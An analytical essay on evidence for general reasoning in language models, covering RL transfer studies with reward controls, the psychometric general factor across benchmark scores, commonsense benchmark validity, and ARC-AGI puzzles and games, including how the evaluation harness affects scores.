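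Results on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives where from a list of clues, show how specific the benefits of training can be. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of GURU, which includes such puzzles, scored 39.4 per cent. Three other models of the same size, trained on mathematics or on scientific and technical problems, scored 1 per cent or less. In mathematics, training on difficult problems rather than mixed ones raised a model's AIME score by 6 points but lowered its score on a simple programming test by 9.

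Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, found much more transfer. They built over 100 programs that generate puzzles and trained a small instruction-tuned Qwen model on one category of puzzle at a time. Training on algorithmic puzzles raised its algebra score from 23.8 to 52.9 per cent and its geometry score from 0.8 to 23.2 per cent. Training on logic raised its score on a group of pattern and cognition tasks from 11.6 to 24.9 per cent. After training on algebra or games, its score on ARC puzzles fell by about 2 points.

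The model scored only 0.8 per cent in geometry before training, so much of its later gain could have come from putting answers in the right format. Training included a separate reward for correct format, and the main comparison was with the model before training, so the design cannot separate better formatting from better reasoning. The gains from training on games are the weakest evidence of general reasoning. Training on games raised algebra scores by 22 points, but in a related experiment it raised scores on an untrained game only from 0 to 3.3 per cent, which makes reasoning learned from games an unlikely cause of the algebra gain.

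There is little evidence so far that larger models transfer more. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on the mathematics problems from GURU. The models improved on mathematics tests they had not trained on, from grade-school problems to AIME. Tan and colleagues found "negligible transfer" outside mathematics. The models improved only slightly at programming and science, and the larger ones got worse at Zebra puzzles.

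These three studies differ in their models, training problems and scoring, so their results don't strictly contradict one another. But the results don't fit the idea that training on any reasoning task strengthens a single ability that helps equally with all the others. When transfer was large, a plausible cause was often that the model had learned the required form. Training on mathematics did little for logic puzzles that the model was unlikely to have seen often.

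### Rewards that have nothing to do with being right

Brain-training researchers needed active controls to separate the effect of a training program's content from its other effects. For a language model, these include practice with the answer format and any side effects of changing the model at all. A suitable control is a copy of the model that goes through the same RL on the same problems, but with rewards that do not depend on whether its answers are correct.

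According to the GURU paper, Shao and others found in 2025 that training with random rewards, and even with rewards for answers known to be wrong, substantially raised Qwen models' mathematics scores. The effect was much weaker in other model families. Qwen's memory of many MATH-500 problems probably explains part of it. If a study compares a Qwen model only with the same model before training, researchers may therefore credit correct rewards with gains that meaningless rewards would also have produced.

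Wang, Wang and colleagues included such controls in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026). They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on artificial logic problems instead of mathematics. Each problem lists facts and rules about invented properties, such as "If Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, then Alice is a mammal", and the model must pick which of four statements follows. They tested the model outside logic on six mathematics benchmarks and two science benchmarks.

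One copy of the model was rewarded for correct answers. Two control copies were trained on the same problems for the same number of steps, but one was rewarded for any answer in the right format and the other was rewarded at random. A fourth copy was trained on correct proofs with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), using the same number of training examples. The table gives average scores in per cent.

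| Training | New logic problems | Eight outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 49.4 |
| RL, reward for correct answers | 90.3 | 55.7 |
| RL, reward for format only | 37.4 | 49.4 |
| RL, random reward | 32.2 | 48.1 |
| SFT on correct proofs | 97.3 | 24.1 |

Only the copy with correct rewards improved on the outside tests, and it improved on all eight. The controls also had practice with the format and changes unrelated to correctness, so these cannot explain the gain. The SFT copy learned the logic problems best but lost half its score on the outside tests. High performance on the trained task is therefore weak evidence of transfer, as it was for people who became very good at the dual n-back.

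The gain also depended on the type of problem. After about 100 steps of training, problems with only "if … then" rules raised the outside average by 2.3 points, while problems that also used "and", "or", "not" and "for all" raised it by 6.3. Wang and colleagues trained another copy on a different kind of logic puzzle, which asks whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once. After 105 steps, the outside average had risen by 4.7 points, about three-quarters of the 6.3-point gain.

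This is the best-controlled evidence of transfer in these studies, but the successful copy may have learned mainly to work for longer before answering, which helps with most mathematics problems. Its answers grew from about 1,700 to 5,600 tokens, while those of the two RL controls shrank to about 1,200 and 900. In one example, the starting model solved an equation, found one valid case and stopped, and was wrong on all eight attempts. The trained copy kept looking for further cases and was right on seven of eight.

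Looking for missed cases is a useful part of reasoning, and it carried over from invented facts about Alice to equations. But it could be a single broadly useful habit, like the rule about sample sizes that Fong, Krantz and Nisbett taught to students. Researchers could test this by rewarding another control copy for long answers, whether or not they are correct. They could also limit every copy to the same answer length in the final tests.

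The result also comes from training on logic and testing mostly on mathematics, which is the easier direction if the GURU researchers are right about familiar subjects. Neither Huan and colleagues nor Cheng, Huang and colleagues reported controls with meaningless rewards, so we don't know how much of the gain from mathematics to other subjects in their experiments would remain after subtracting the gain from such a control.

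### What the first training already covered

If a copy of Qwen trains only on mathematics problems and then answers more medical questions correctly, its medical knowledge came from its first training, which included text about medicine, programming and planning. A controlled experiment can show that the mathematics training caused the improvement, but not whether it built a general ability or made better use of skills the model already had, such as writing out longer working or using a strategy it seldom chose.

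A failure to transfer is just as hard to interpret. If a base model already had a general reasoning ability, further training on mathematics might add only mathematical techniques and leave its scores in other subjects unchanged. Similarly, a person who already reasons well can take a trigonometry course and reason no better about politics. Transfer experiments measure the effect of the added training, so a result near zero is weak evidence about what the model could do beforehand.

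Training on mathematics should improve scores in some other subjects even if the model has learned only a collection of narrow skills, because two subjects can share a strategy. Higher programming scores after mathematics training are therefore only modest evidence that the model reasons in a general way. The evidence would be stronger if the tested subject shared no obvious strategy with the training and the model had little earlier training on that subject.

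Researchers could train a model from the beginning on text that leaves out a whole subject, and teach it reasoning in other subjects. They would then give it a short textbook on the missing subject and measure how much practice it needs compared with a copy that had no reasoning training. This would test preparation for future learning, as Bransford and Schwartz proposed for people. It would be expensive, and leaving out a subject completely is difficult because mathematics and logic appear in so many kinds of text. The experiments with Qwen, Gemma and other existing models began after the first training had finished, so the researchers could not control what text it included.

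## Correlated benchmark scores and the general factor

Researchers can also compare many trained models to see whether those that do well on one benchmark do well on the rest. They usually do, and some researchers take this as a sign of general ability. Psychologists have argued since 1904 about whether the same inference is valid for people.

### From correlations to a first component

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every pair of tests correlates positively, the positive manifold. Spearman explained it by a single hidden ability, *g*, or general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises the case for *g*: the pattern appears across populations and cultures, estimates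 of *g* from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, and *g* predicts education, job performance and health.

Researchers often measure the strength of the pattern by extracting the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from person to person. They first rescale each test's scores to have a variance of 1, and they require the squared weights to add up to 1. With *k* tests the total variance is *k*, so the component's share of the total is its own variance divided by *k*.

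The calculation is easy when every pair of tests has the same positive correlation, *r*. The best weights are then equal, at 1/√*k* each. The variance of the sum comes from *k* variances of 1 and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of *r*, all divided by *k*:

variance of the first component = [*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*] ÷ *k* = 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*

share of the total variance = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) ÷ *k*.

If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5, or 60 per cent, of the variance. It would account for 20 per cent even if the tests were unrelated, so the baseline for comparison is 20 per cent, not zero. In people, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent.

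### Thomson's reply

In 1916 another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, pointed out that the same correlations can arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 independent skills, so a person who is good at one is no more likely to be good at another. Each test draws on a random half of them, and a person's score is the sum of their levels in those 50 skills. If each skill has a variance of 1, scores on each test have a variance of 50.

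Any two tests will share about 25 skills, because each of the 50 skills in the first test has an even chance of being in the second. Only the shared skills make the two scores rise and fall together, so the covariance is 25 and the correlation is 25 ÷ 50, or 0.5. The correlation depends on the proportion of skills each test uses, not the total number, so tests that each draw on 70 per cent of the skills would correlate at 0.7. With five tests that each draw on half the skills, the first component accounts for 60 per cent of the variance, the top of the usual human range, though nobody in the example has a general ability.

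In Thomson's example, the component still correlates at about 0.91 with a person's total across all 100 skills, so it is a good index of the person's overall skill. Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, which is a statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes it. Thomson accepted a form of psychometric *g* but denied psychological *g*. Later psychologists added other explanations, including mutualism, in which separate abilities help each other develop. For example, a child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier and then learns more words by reading.

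Thomson's overlapping skills resemble Thorndike's identical elements. Benchmarks for language models also overlap, since nearly all of them require understanding English instructions and answering in a set format, and many require some arithmetic.

### One factor in hundreds of models

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, treated models as if they were people taking a set of tests. They collected the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. On 12 tests, every correlation was positive. The average was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. (Their statistical model sets aside variance that only some of the tests share. A plain first component would have at least 75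 per cent, by the formula above.)

Test scores correlate more strongly across models than across people, partly because models take longer tests. A model can answer thousands of questions without tiring, which makes its scores more reliable, and more reliable scores correlate more strongly. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63.

Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four narrower abilities below the general one: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, specialised knowledge, and reading and writing. That model did not give a usable solution, but one with a general factor and a single narrower factor for knowledge and reading together did fit. The tests included no spatial problems and no good measure of fluid reasoning. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning expertise that the AI models picked up in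 training.

More recent models give a similar result. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variance. They took this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

Positive correlations between benchmark scores hardly favour either account, because general reasoning and many narrow skills in Thomson's arrangement would both produce them. Their absence would have been more informative, because it would have been strong evidence against a general ability.

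### Has the factor weakened?

Krakauer examined whether the pattern has changed over time, using 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing. Nineteen models had complete scores on a set of five benchmarks, and the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in those scores. Krakauer then divided the models by release date and used four benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH, the programming test HumanEval, and MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. The table compares the reported shares of variance with the shares the formula gives for the average correlation.

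| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Share by the formula | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 93% | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 57% | 64% |

In the last row the correlations were uneven, which makes the first component larger than the formula predicts.

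Krakauer argues that all developers at first built larger models and used more data, which raised every score together. In this account, developers later began to specialise, and models came to rely on tools for some of their work. The first component's fall from 92 to 64 per cent is poor evidence for this, because the last figure rests on four models. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of the seven models from mid-2024, one shuffle in 20 produced a first component of 64 per cent or more. Unrelated scores from only four models would reach that level more often. Krakauer accepts that the last period has too few models for a statistical test.

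The smaller fall, from 92 to 80 per cent, is also uncertain. With eight models in one period and seven in the next, chance alone could easily lower the correlation between two benchmarks from 0.90 to 0.73. Ceiling effects could also cause a fall. Once every leading model scores above 90 per cent on GSM8K, the remaining differences are largely noise, so correlations with other benchmarks fall even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as before.

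Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the five-benchmark scores and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He took this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself creates negative correlations. If five tests all correlate equally, removing their first component leaves every pair with a correlation of −1 ÷ (5 − 1), or −0.25, even if there are no trade-offs.

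Some benchmarks did not fit this pattern. MATH still correlated at 0.59 with GPQA-Diamond, the difficult science benchmark, and GSM8K at 0.53 with HumanEval. These correlations may reflect one narrower ability for hard problems and another for carrying out routine steps, although 19 models are too few to be sure.

### Size, release date and shared training data

Model size could make benchmark scores correlate if larger models can store more separate skills. Similarly, large supermarkets usually stock more kinds of cheese, more wine and more toys than small ones because they have more room, so these numbers correlate across shops. If model size correlates at *a* with each of two scores, and nothing else connects them, the scores will correlate with each other at *a*². A correlation of 0.7 with size would be enough to produce a correlation of 0.49 between two otherwise unrelated benchmarks.

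Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In Ilić and Gignac's data, parameter count correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. Scores rose more slowly with size above about 10 billion parameters.

Release date has a similar effect, because newer models tend to be better at everything. In Krakauer's data, date alone accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. Removing this trend lowered the first component's share of the variance across five benchmarks from 90 to 77 per cent. Scores also rose and fell together among models released within a few months of each other, so date cannot be the whole explanation. But models released in the same month can differ greatly in size.

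Shared training data is harder to adjust for. Developers draw on much of the same web text, and many models on Hugging Face are modified versions of a few base models. Developers also train with well-known benchmarks in mind. Ilić and Gignac could not adjust for differences in training data, because too few developers had published the details.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns tried to separate model size from ability, using 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning and language problems. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted. By the formula, this would lower the first component's share of the variance from about 66 to 51 per cent, so size explains some of the pattern, but much of it remains.

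An ordinary factor analysis of these scores produced one dominant factor with 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks shared. Kearns then built a model in which each ability depends partly on size:

ability = (weight) × log(number of parameters) + (remainder).

In this model, scores start at the level of random guessing and rise along an S-shaped curve as ability increases. Three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance, and Kearns concluded that the general factor had been a proxy for size.

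Another of Kearns's results casts doubt on this conclusion. A version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size divided the variance almost identically, into 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. The method also allows the factors to correlate, so a more general ability could still underlie them. Kearns's model predicted scores more accurately than a rival method on 12 of the 19 tasks left out of the analysis, but the average improvement could easily have been due to chance.

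Even a perfect adjustment for model size would not show whether correlated scores reflect general reasoning, because the correlations are the same whether larger models reason better in a general way or simply hold more narrow skills. In the first case, size is a cause of the ability, so removing its effect also removes some of the ability. In the second, the adjustment removes a misleading influence.

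### Comparing abilities and formats

A better-designed set of tests can show more than a single factor. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each of several abilities by several methods and correlating all the results. They called the resulting grid of correlations a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The table gives an example with invented figures for two abilities (reasoning and factual recall) and two formats.

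| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Reasoning, open answer | Recall, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, open answer | **0.75** | | |
| Recall, multiple choice | 0.45 | 0.30 | |
| Recall, open answer | 0.30 | 0.45 | **0.70** |

The correlations in bold are between tests of the same ability in different formats. They are high, which is convergent evidence. The other correlations, between tests of different abilities, are lower, which is discriminant evidence. These are 0.45 when the tests share a format and 0.30 when they don't, because a shared format also raises correlations a little. If the 0.45 and 0.75 figures were swapped, the tests would mostly be measuring skill at multiple choice or at writing answers.

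Ilić and Gignac's correlations do not show this pattern. They classed HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, as a test of fluid reasoning. It correlated at 0.95 with WinoGrande, which they classed as reading, but at only 0.58 with GSM8K and 0.45 with a set of elementary mathematics problems, both of which they also classed as fluid reasoning. Differences in format cannot fully explain this, because the elementary mathematics problems were also multiple choice.

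Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use with people and compared each with an AI benchmark for a similar ability. Scores on matrix puzzles made of pictures correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, one of Chollet's puzzle benchmarks, but at only 0.09 with average scores on standard benchmarks. A good test of abstract visual reasoning might well produce this pattern of correlations. But the 0.87 correlation comes from only six models, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. Across ten models, the other two tests correlated at 0.43 and 0.24 with their matching benchmarks, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

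The format of the matrix puzzles also affected people and models differently. People averaged 81 per cent on the picture version and about 44 per cent on a version written in symbols, while models generally did better with the symbols. The two versions used different problems, so part of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. But it is unsafe to assume that both versions measure the same ability equally well in people and models.

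### Do commonsense benchmarks predict related tasks?

If a test measures a broad ability, its scores should predict performance on other tasks that need that ability. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) checked this for four common-sense benchmarks, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande. It tested 23 models from six families on these benchmarks and on eight other tasks that require unstated everyday knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm or working out what an indirect request means.

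Benchmark scores reliably predicted performance on only a few of the tasks. The clearest results were for False Beliefs, which tests whether a model can keep track of what a character wrongly believes, and TRIP, which tests whether it can judge if a series of physical events is plausible. Correlations for several other tasks were weak, and some were negative. On average, a model's rank on a commonsense benchmark differed from its rank on one of these tasks by six places out of 23.

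No correlation between the commonsense benchmarks and the tasks remained statistically significant after Gevers and Daelemans adjusted for model size, model family and scores on benchmarks unrelated to common sense. Overall, benchmarks correlated less strongly with tasks on the same subject, such as a social benchmark with a social task, than with tasks on other subjects. A single general ability could explain why subject labels matter so little, but it should also have produced positive correlations between the benchmarks and nearly all the tasks.

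Noise may have hidden some of the relationships, because one of the tasks had only 31 questions and 23 models are few for so many adjustments. Gevers and Daelemans therefore fitted a prediction to five model families and tested it on the sixth. The table shows how much of the variation in accuracy the prediction captured, first using only model size and unrelated benchmarks, then with commonsense scores added. A negative figure means the prediction was worse than assuming every model had average accuracy.

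| Task | Without commonsense scores | With commonsense scores |
|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | −28% | 48% |
| TRIP | 4% | 45% |

So the benchmarks contain useful information about these two tasks, even for an unfamiliar family of models. For sarcasm and one of the social tasks, every prediction was less accurate than assuming the average score. Four revised benchmarks, whose makers had removed or reworded faulty questions, predicted the tasks no better than the originals. WinoGrande correlated at 0.88 with False Beliefs, while its reworded version correlated at only 0.35.

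### Rating what a task demands

Subject labels are a crude guide to what a task requires. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) instead starts by rating how much each question demands of several abilities. According to *ADeLe*, Microsoft's account of the same method, the method describes tasks and models in the same terms, so researchers can predict results on new tasks and trace failures to particular weaknesses.

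The method has 18 rating scales, each with written instructions. The scales include logical and quantitative reasoning, attention, spatial reasoning, verbal comprehension and several fields of knowledge. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them to choose smaller sets of test questions. It describes how the language model GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on every scale.

Suppose one medical question is rated 4 for logical reasoning and 1 for scientific knowledge, and another is rated 1 for reasoning and 4 for knowledge. An ordinary medical benchmark would count both towards one score. If a model usually fails questions rated above 3 for reasoning, even those that need little knowledge, a researcher can use the separate ratings to see this pattern and predict that the model will fail the first question.

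Such ratings also allow a more direct test of general reasoning. A researcher could choose questions from medicine, law and planning that are matched for reasoning demand and place low demands on everything else. If a model uses one ability in all three subjects, its success rate should fall at about the same level of reasoning demand in each. If it relies on narrow skills, its success rate would depend heavily on the subject, even for questions with the same ratings.

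The ratings need checking, though, because a language model produced them and they may partly reflect how unusual a question looks. Predictions based on them could then succeed because models do worse on rare kinds of question.

### Useful for prediction, whatever its cause

Defenders of the general factor can accept much of this criticism and still argue that the factor is worth measuring. Someone choosing a model for office work wants to know which will do better, and may not care whether the advantage comes from one ability or many. Kearns describes a study of 77 models in which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues reduced seven benchmark scores to three components, the first of which accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance. They used the results of weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do on complex tasks outside the seven benchmarks. Their predictions were more accurate than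 those based on model size or computing power.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, use a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*d* × (ability − difficulty))).

*d* measures how sharply a question separates stronger models from weaker ones. When *d* is 1, a model has a 73 per cent chance of answering correctly if its ability is one unit above the question's difficulty, and a 27 per cent chance if it is one unit below. Truong and colleagues fitted this relationship to 6,612 saved versions of models and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. Once they knew the properties of the questions, they needed only 50 questions per benchmark to estimate reliably how a model's performance grows with the computing power used in training. An ability measured on one benchmark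 also predicted scores on others, provided that the benchmarks were meant to measure the same thing.

Thomson's example shows how test scores can predict one another without a general ability. The sum of the five tests correlates at about 0.65 with a sixth test that draws on half of the same 100 skills, while any one of the five correlates with it at only 0.5. The sum predicts better because it covers more of the skills that the sixth test might need. But the correlation drops to zero if the sixth test draws only on skills outside the original 100, even though a general ability would still help with such a test.

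## The ARC-AGI puzzles and games

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* along with a set of puzzles meant to require no skills that a system had already practised. He argued that skill at chess or arithmetic is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can always increase a system's skill by adding training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed instead to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills.

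### Chollet's definition

Chollet's formula applies to a scope, which is the set of tasks on which someone wants to compare systems. In simplified form, for systems that reach the same level of skill, it is

intelligence = average over the scope of [difficulty of generalization ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)].

Prior knowledge is whatever the system already has that bears on the task, and experience is the relevant information it gains from practice. The difficulty of generalization is the share of the solution that the practice does not supply. It is 0 if the practice covers every situation in the test, and close to 1 if it covers almost none. (The full formula also weights tasks by their value and by the level of skill reached, and allows for different courses of training.)

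Suppose two systems play a new game equally well, and the difficulty of generalization is 0.6 for both. If one has prior knowledge of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, Chollet's formula gives it a value of 0.6 ÷ 0.3, or 2. If the other has the same prior knowledge but experience of 1.1, its value is 0.6 ÷ 1.2, or 0.5. An ordinary benchmark would show a tie, although the first system learned four times as efficiently. Bransford and Schwartz also wanted to measure learning speed, but Chollet's formula accounts for what the learner knew at the start.

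Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and no general method can find that program. His puzzles control them indirectly. Each puzzle follows its own rule, gives only a few examples, and requires only knowledge that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical. A person therefore brings little relevant prior knowledge or experience to a puzzle. A language model may have read about such puzzles or practised on a million of them, and its score alone is not enough to tell which.

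### A grid puzzle

Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Language models usually receive the grids as numbers. In this invented example, 0 is black, 1 is blue and 2 is red.

```
          Example 1     Example 2     Test
Before    1 1 0 0 0     1 0 0 0 0     0 1 1 0 0
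          1 1 0 1 0     1 0 0 0 1     1 1 0 0 1
          0 0 0 0 0     1 1 0 0 1     0 1 0 0 1

After     2 2 0 0 0     2 0 0 0 0         ?
          2 2 0 1 0     2 0 0 0 1
          0 0 0 0 0     2 2 0 0 1
```

Each grid has two blue shapes, and the larger one turns red. In the test grid, the five-cell shape on the left should turn red and the two-cell shape should stay blue. Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and many rules involve several steps.

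### A game without instructions

Chollet later founded the ARC Prize Foundation with Mike Knoop to run the tests and offer prizes. The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a third version that replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games come with no explanation of the controls, rules or aim.

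One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to press keys to find out what moves, work out what ends a level, and then learn how the guards and patrols behave. Nine of the 13 people who tried it finished all nine levels.

The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and aimed for levels that random play would win less than once in 10,000 attempts. They also checked pairs of games for similarity, and considered two games too alike if one program that played both was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. This check resembles Singley and Anderson's method of counting the rules that two tasks share, but it compares the games only with one another, not with anything a model has practised.

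Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps the other 110 private, and designed them to be harder than the public games and different from them. It uses 55 of the private games to test companies' models and the other 55 for its competition.

### The human baseline

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave the human score as 100 per cent, but this is not an average. About ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it. The figures for the public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 342 attempts, of which 145 (42 per cent) were successful. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another, bp35.

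The older puzzles have the same ambiguity. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, cites a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64 per cent on a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Each puzzle was assigned to ten workers, and at least one of them solved it in 99 per cent of cases.

In the games, the score depends on the number of moves as well as on finishing. For each level,

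level score = (human baseline ÷ moves used)².

The human baseline is the number of moves taken by the median person among those who completed the level. If the baseline is 10 moves, a system that takes 20 scores 25 per cent on the level, and one that takes 50 scores 4 per cent. The foundation stops a system at five times the baseline, and limits the credit for beating it. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last counts five times as much as the first.

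A score of 25 per cent could therefore mean that a system completed every level of every game but used twice as many moves as people did, or that it played efficiently but got stuck early. The baseline also leaves out everyone who failed a level, so a system that matches it is doing better than a typical person.

### Seven years of scores

The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did much worse, scoring 0 per cent with GPT-3 in 2020 and 5 per cent with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing power. In his announcement, which Willison (2024) quotes, Chollet called this a "step-function increase" in ability and said that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles.

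ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24 per cent and cost 20 cents per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By November 2026 the best scores in ARC Prize's *Results* were 98.5 per cent on the first version and 95.8 per cent on the second.

ARC-AGI-3 was released on 25 March 2026, and scores on it rose from below 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in less than six months. The table shows results on private games. The harnesses differ in what information a model can keep from one move to the next.

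| Model | Date of result | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.2% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
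| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Before launch, ARC Prize had predicted that AI systems would still need many more moves than people even once they could solve the games. That prediction was wrong, and because ARC Prize made it in advance, the result is more informative than the score alone. However, Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, compared with roughly $13 for a person's time.

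The foundation announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 per cent. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent, and the $700,000 grand prize for the games remains unclaimed. Entries have to run offline on limited hardware, so they could not use the largest commercial models.

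Success at the puzzles did not guarantee success at the games. In ARC Prize's results for autumn 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, they scored 72.4 and 2.6 per cent respectively. The games may need abilities that the puzzles do not, such as exploring and keeping track of a long history. Inkling 2 Small may also have been trained heavily on grid puzzles, or the two models may have played the games with different harnesses.

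### What should a model remember between moves?

In spring 2026 the foundation studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1 per cent. It attributed the failures to three systematic errors, which The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes as errors of reasoning. After reading the analysis, OpenAI examined games played by its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model scored 7.8 per cent, which was puzzlingly low given that it had solved long-open problems in mathematics.

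OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of Sol's difficulty to the harness. OpenAI's models reason privately before each reply. The harness deleted that reasoning after every move, so Sol had access to its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

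OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI also estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent. (News reports compared the 38.3 per cent with Opus 5's 30.2, but Opus 5 had played the harder private games.)

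People remember their thoughts from one move to the next. Someone who forgot them after every move and had only a few written notes would probably do badly at tu93 too. OpenAI's settings therefore make the test more like the one the foundation gave people.

The foundation replied that it wanted one simple setup for every company's models, so that differences in score would come from the models. ARC Prize argues that the standard harness supplies everything a player needs and leaves the model to decide what to write down, so the test also measures how well the model takes notes. But the instructions gave the model little help with note-taking. They stated that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn, but did not mention that its private reasoning would disappear.

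Astra's scores at different settings for how much it reasons before each move suggest that the loss of private reasoning mattered a great deal.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra did twice as well with private reasoning switched off as with a little, probably because it then did its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness kept. With the other harness, the setting made hardly any difference. The models' ranking also depends on the harness, since Claude Fable 5.2 beats Astra with the standard one and loses to it with the other.

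The foundation's second reason for a plain setup was to keep out help designed for the test. It released its own harness that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying people's moves. A programmer can give subtler help by studying some of the games and building in useful strategies.

The foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the other public games to find out how far such help carries over. A harness from Duke University let a model run code to search the record of its moves. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, tr87, but stayed at 0 on bp35. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as clear evidence that success on games a harness's designers have seen does not transfer to unseen ones.

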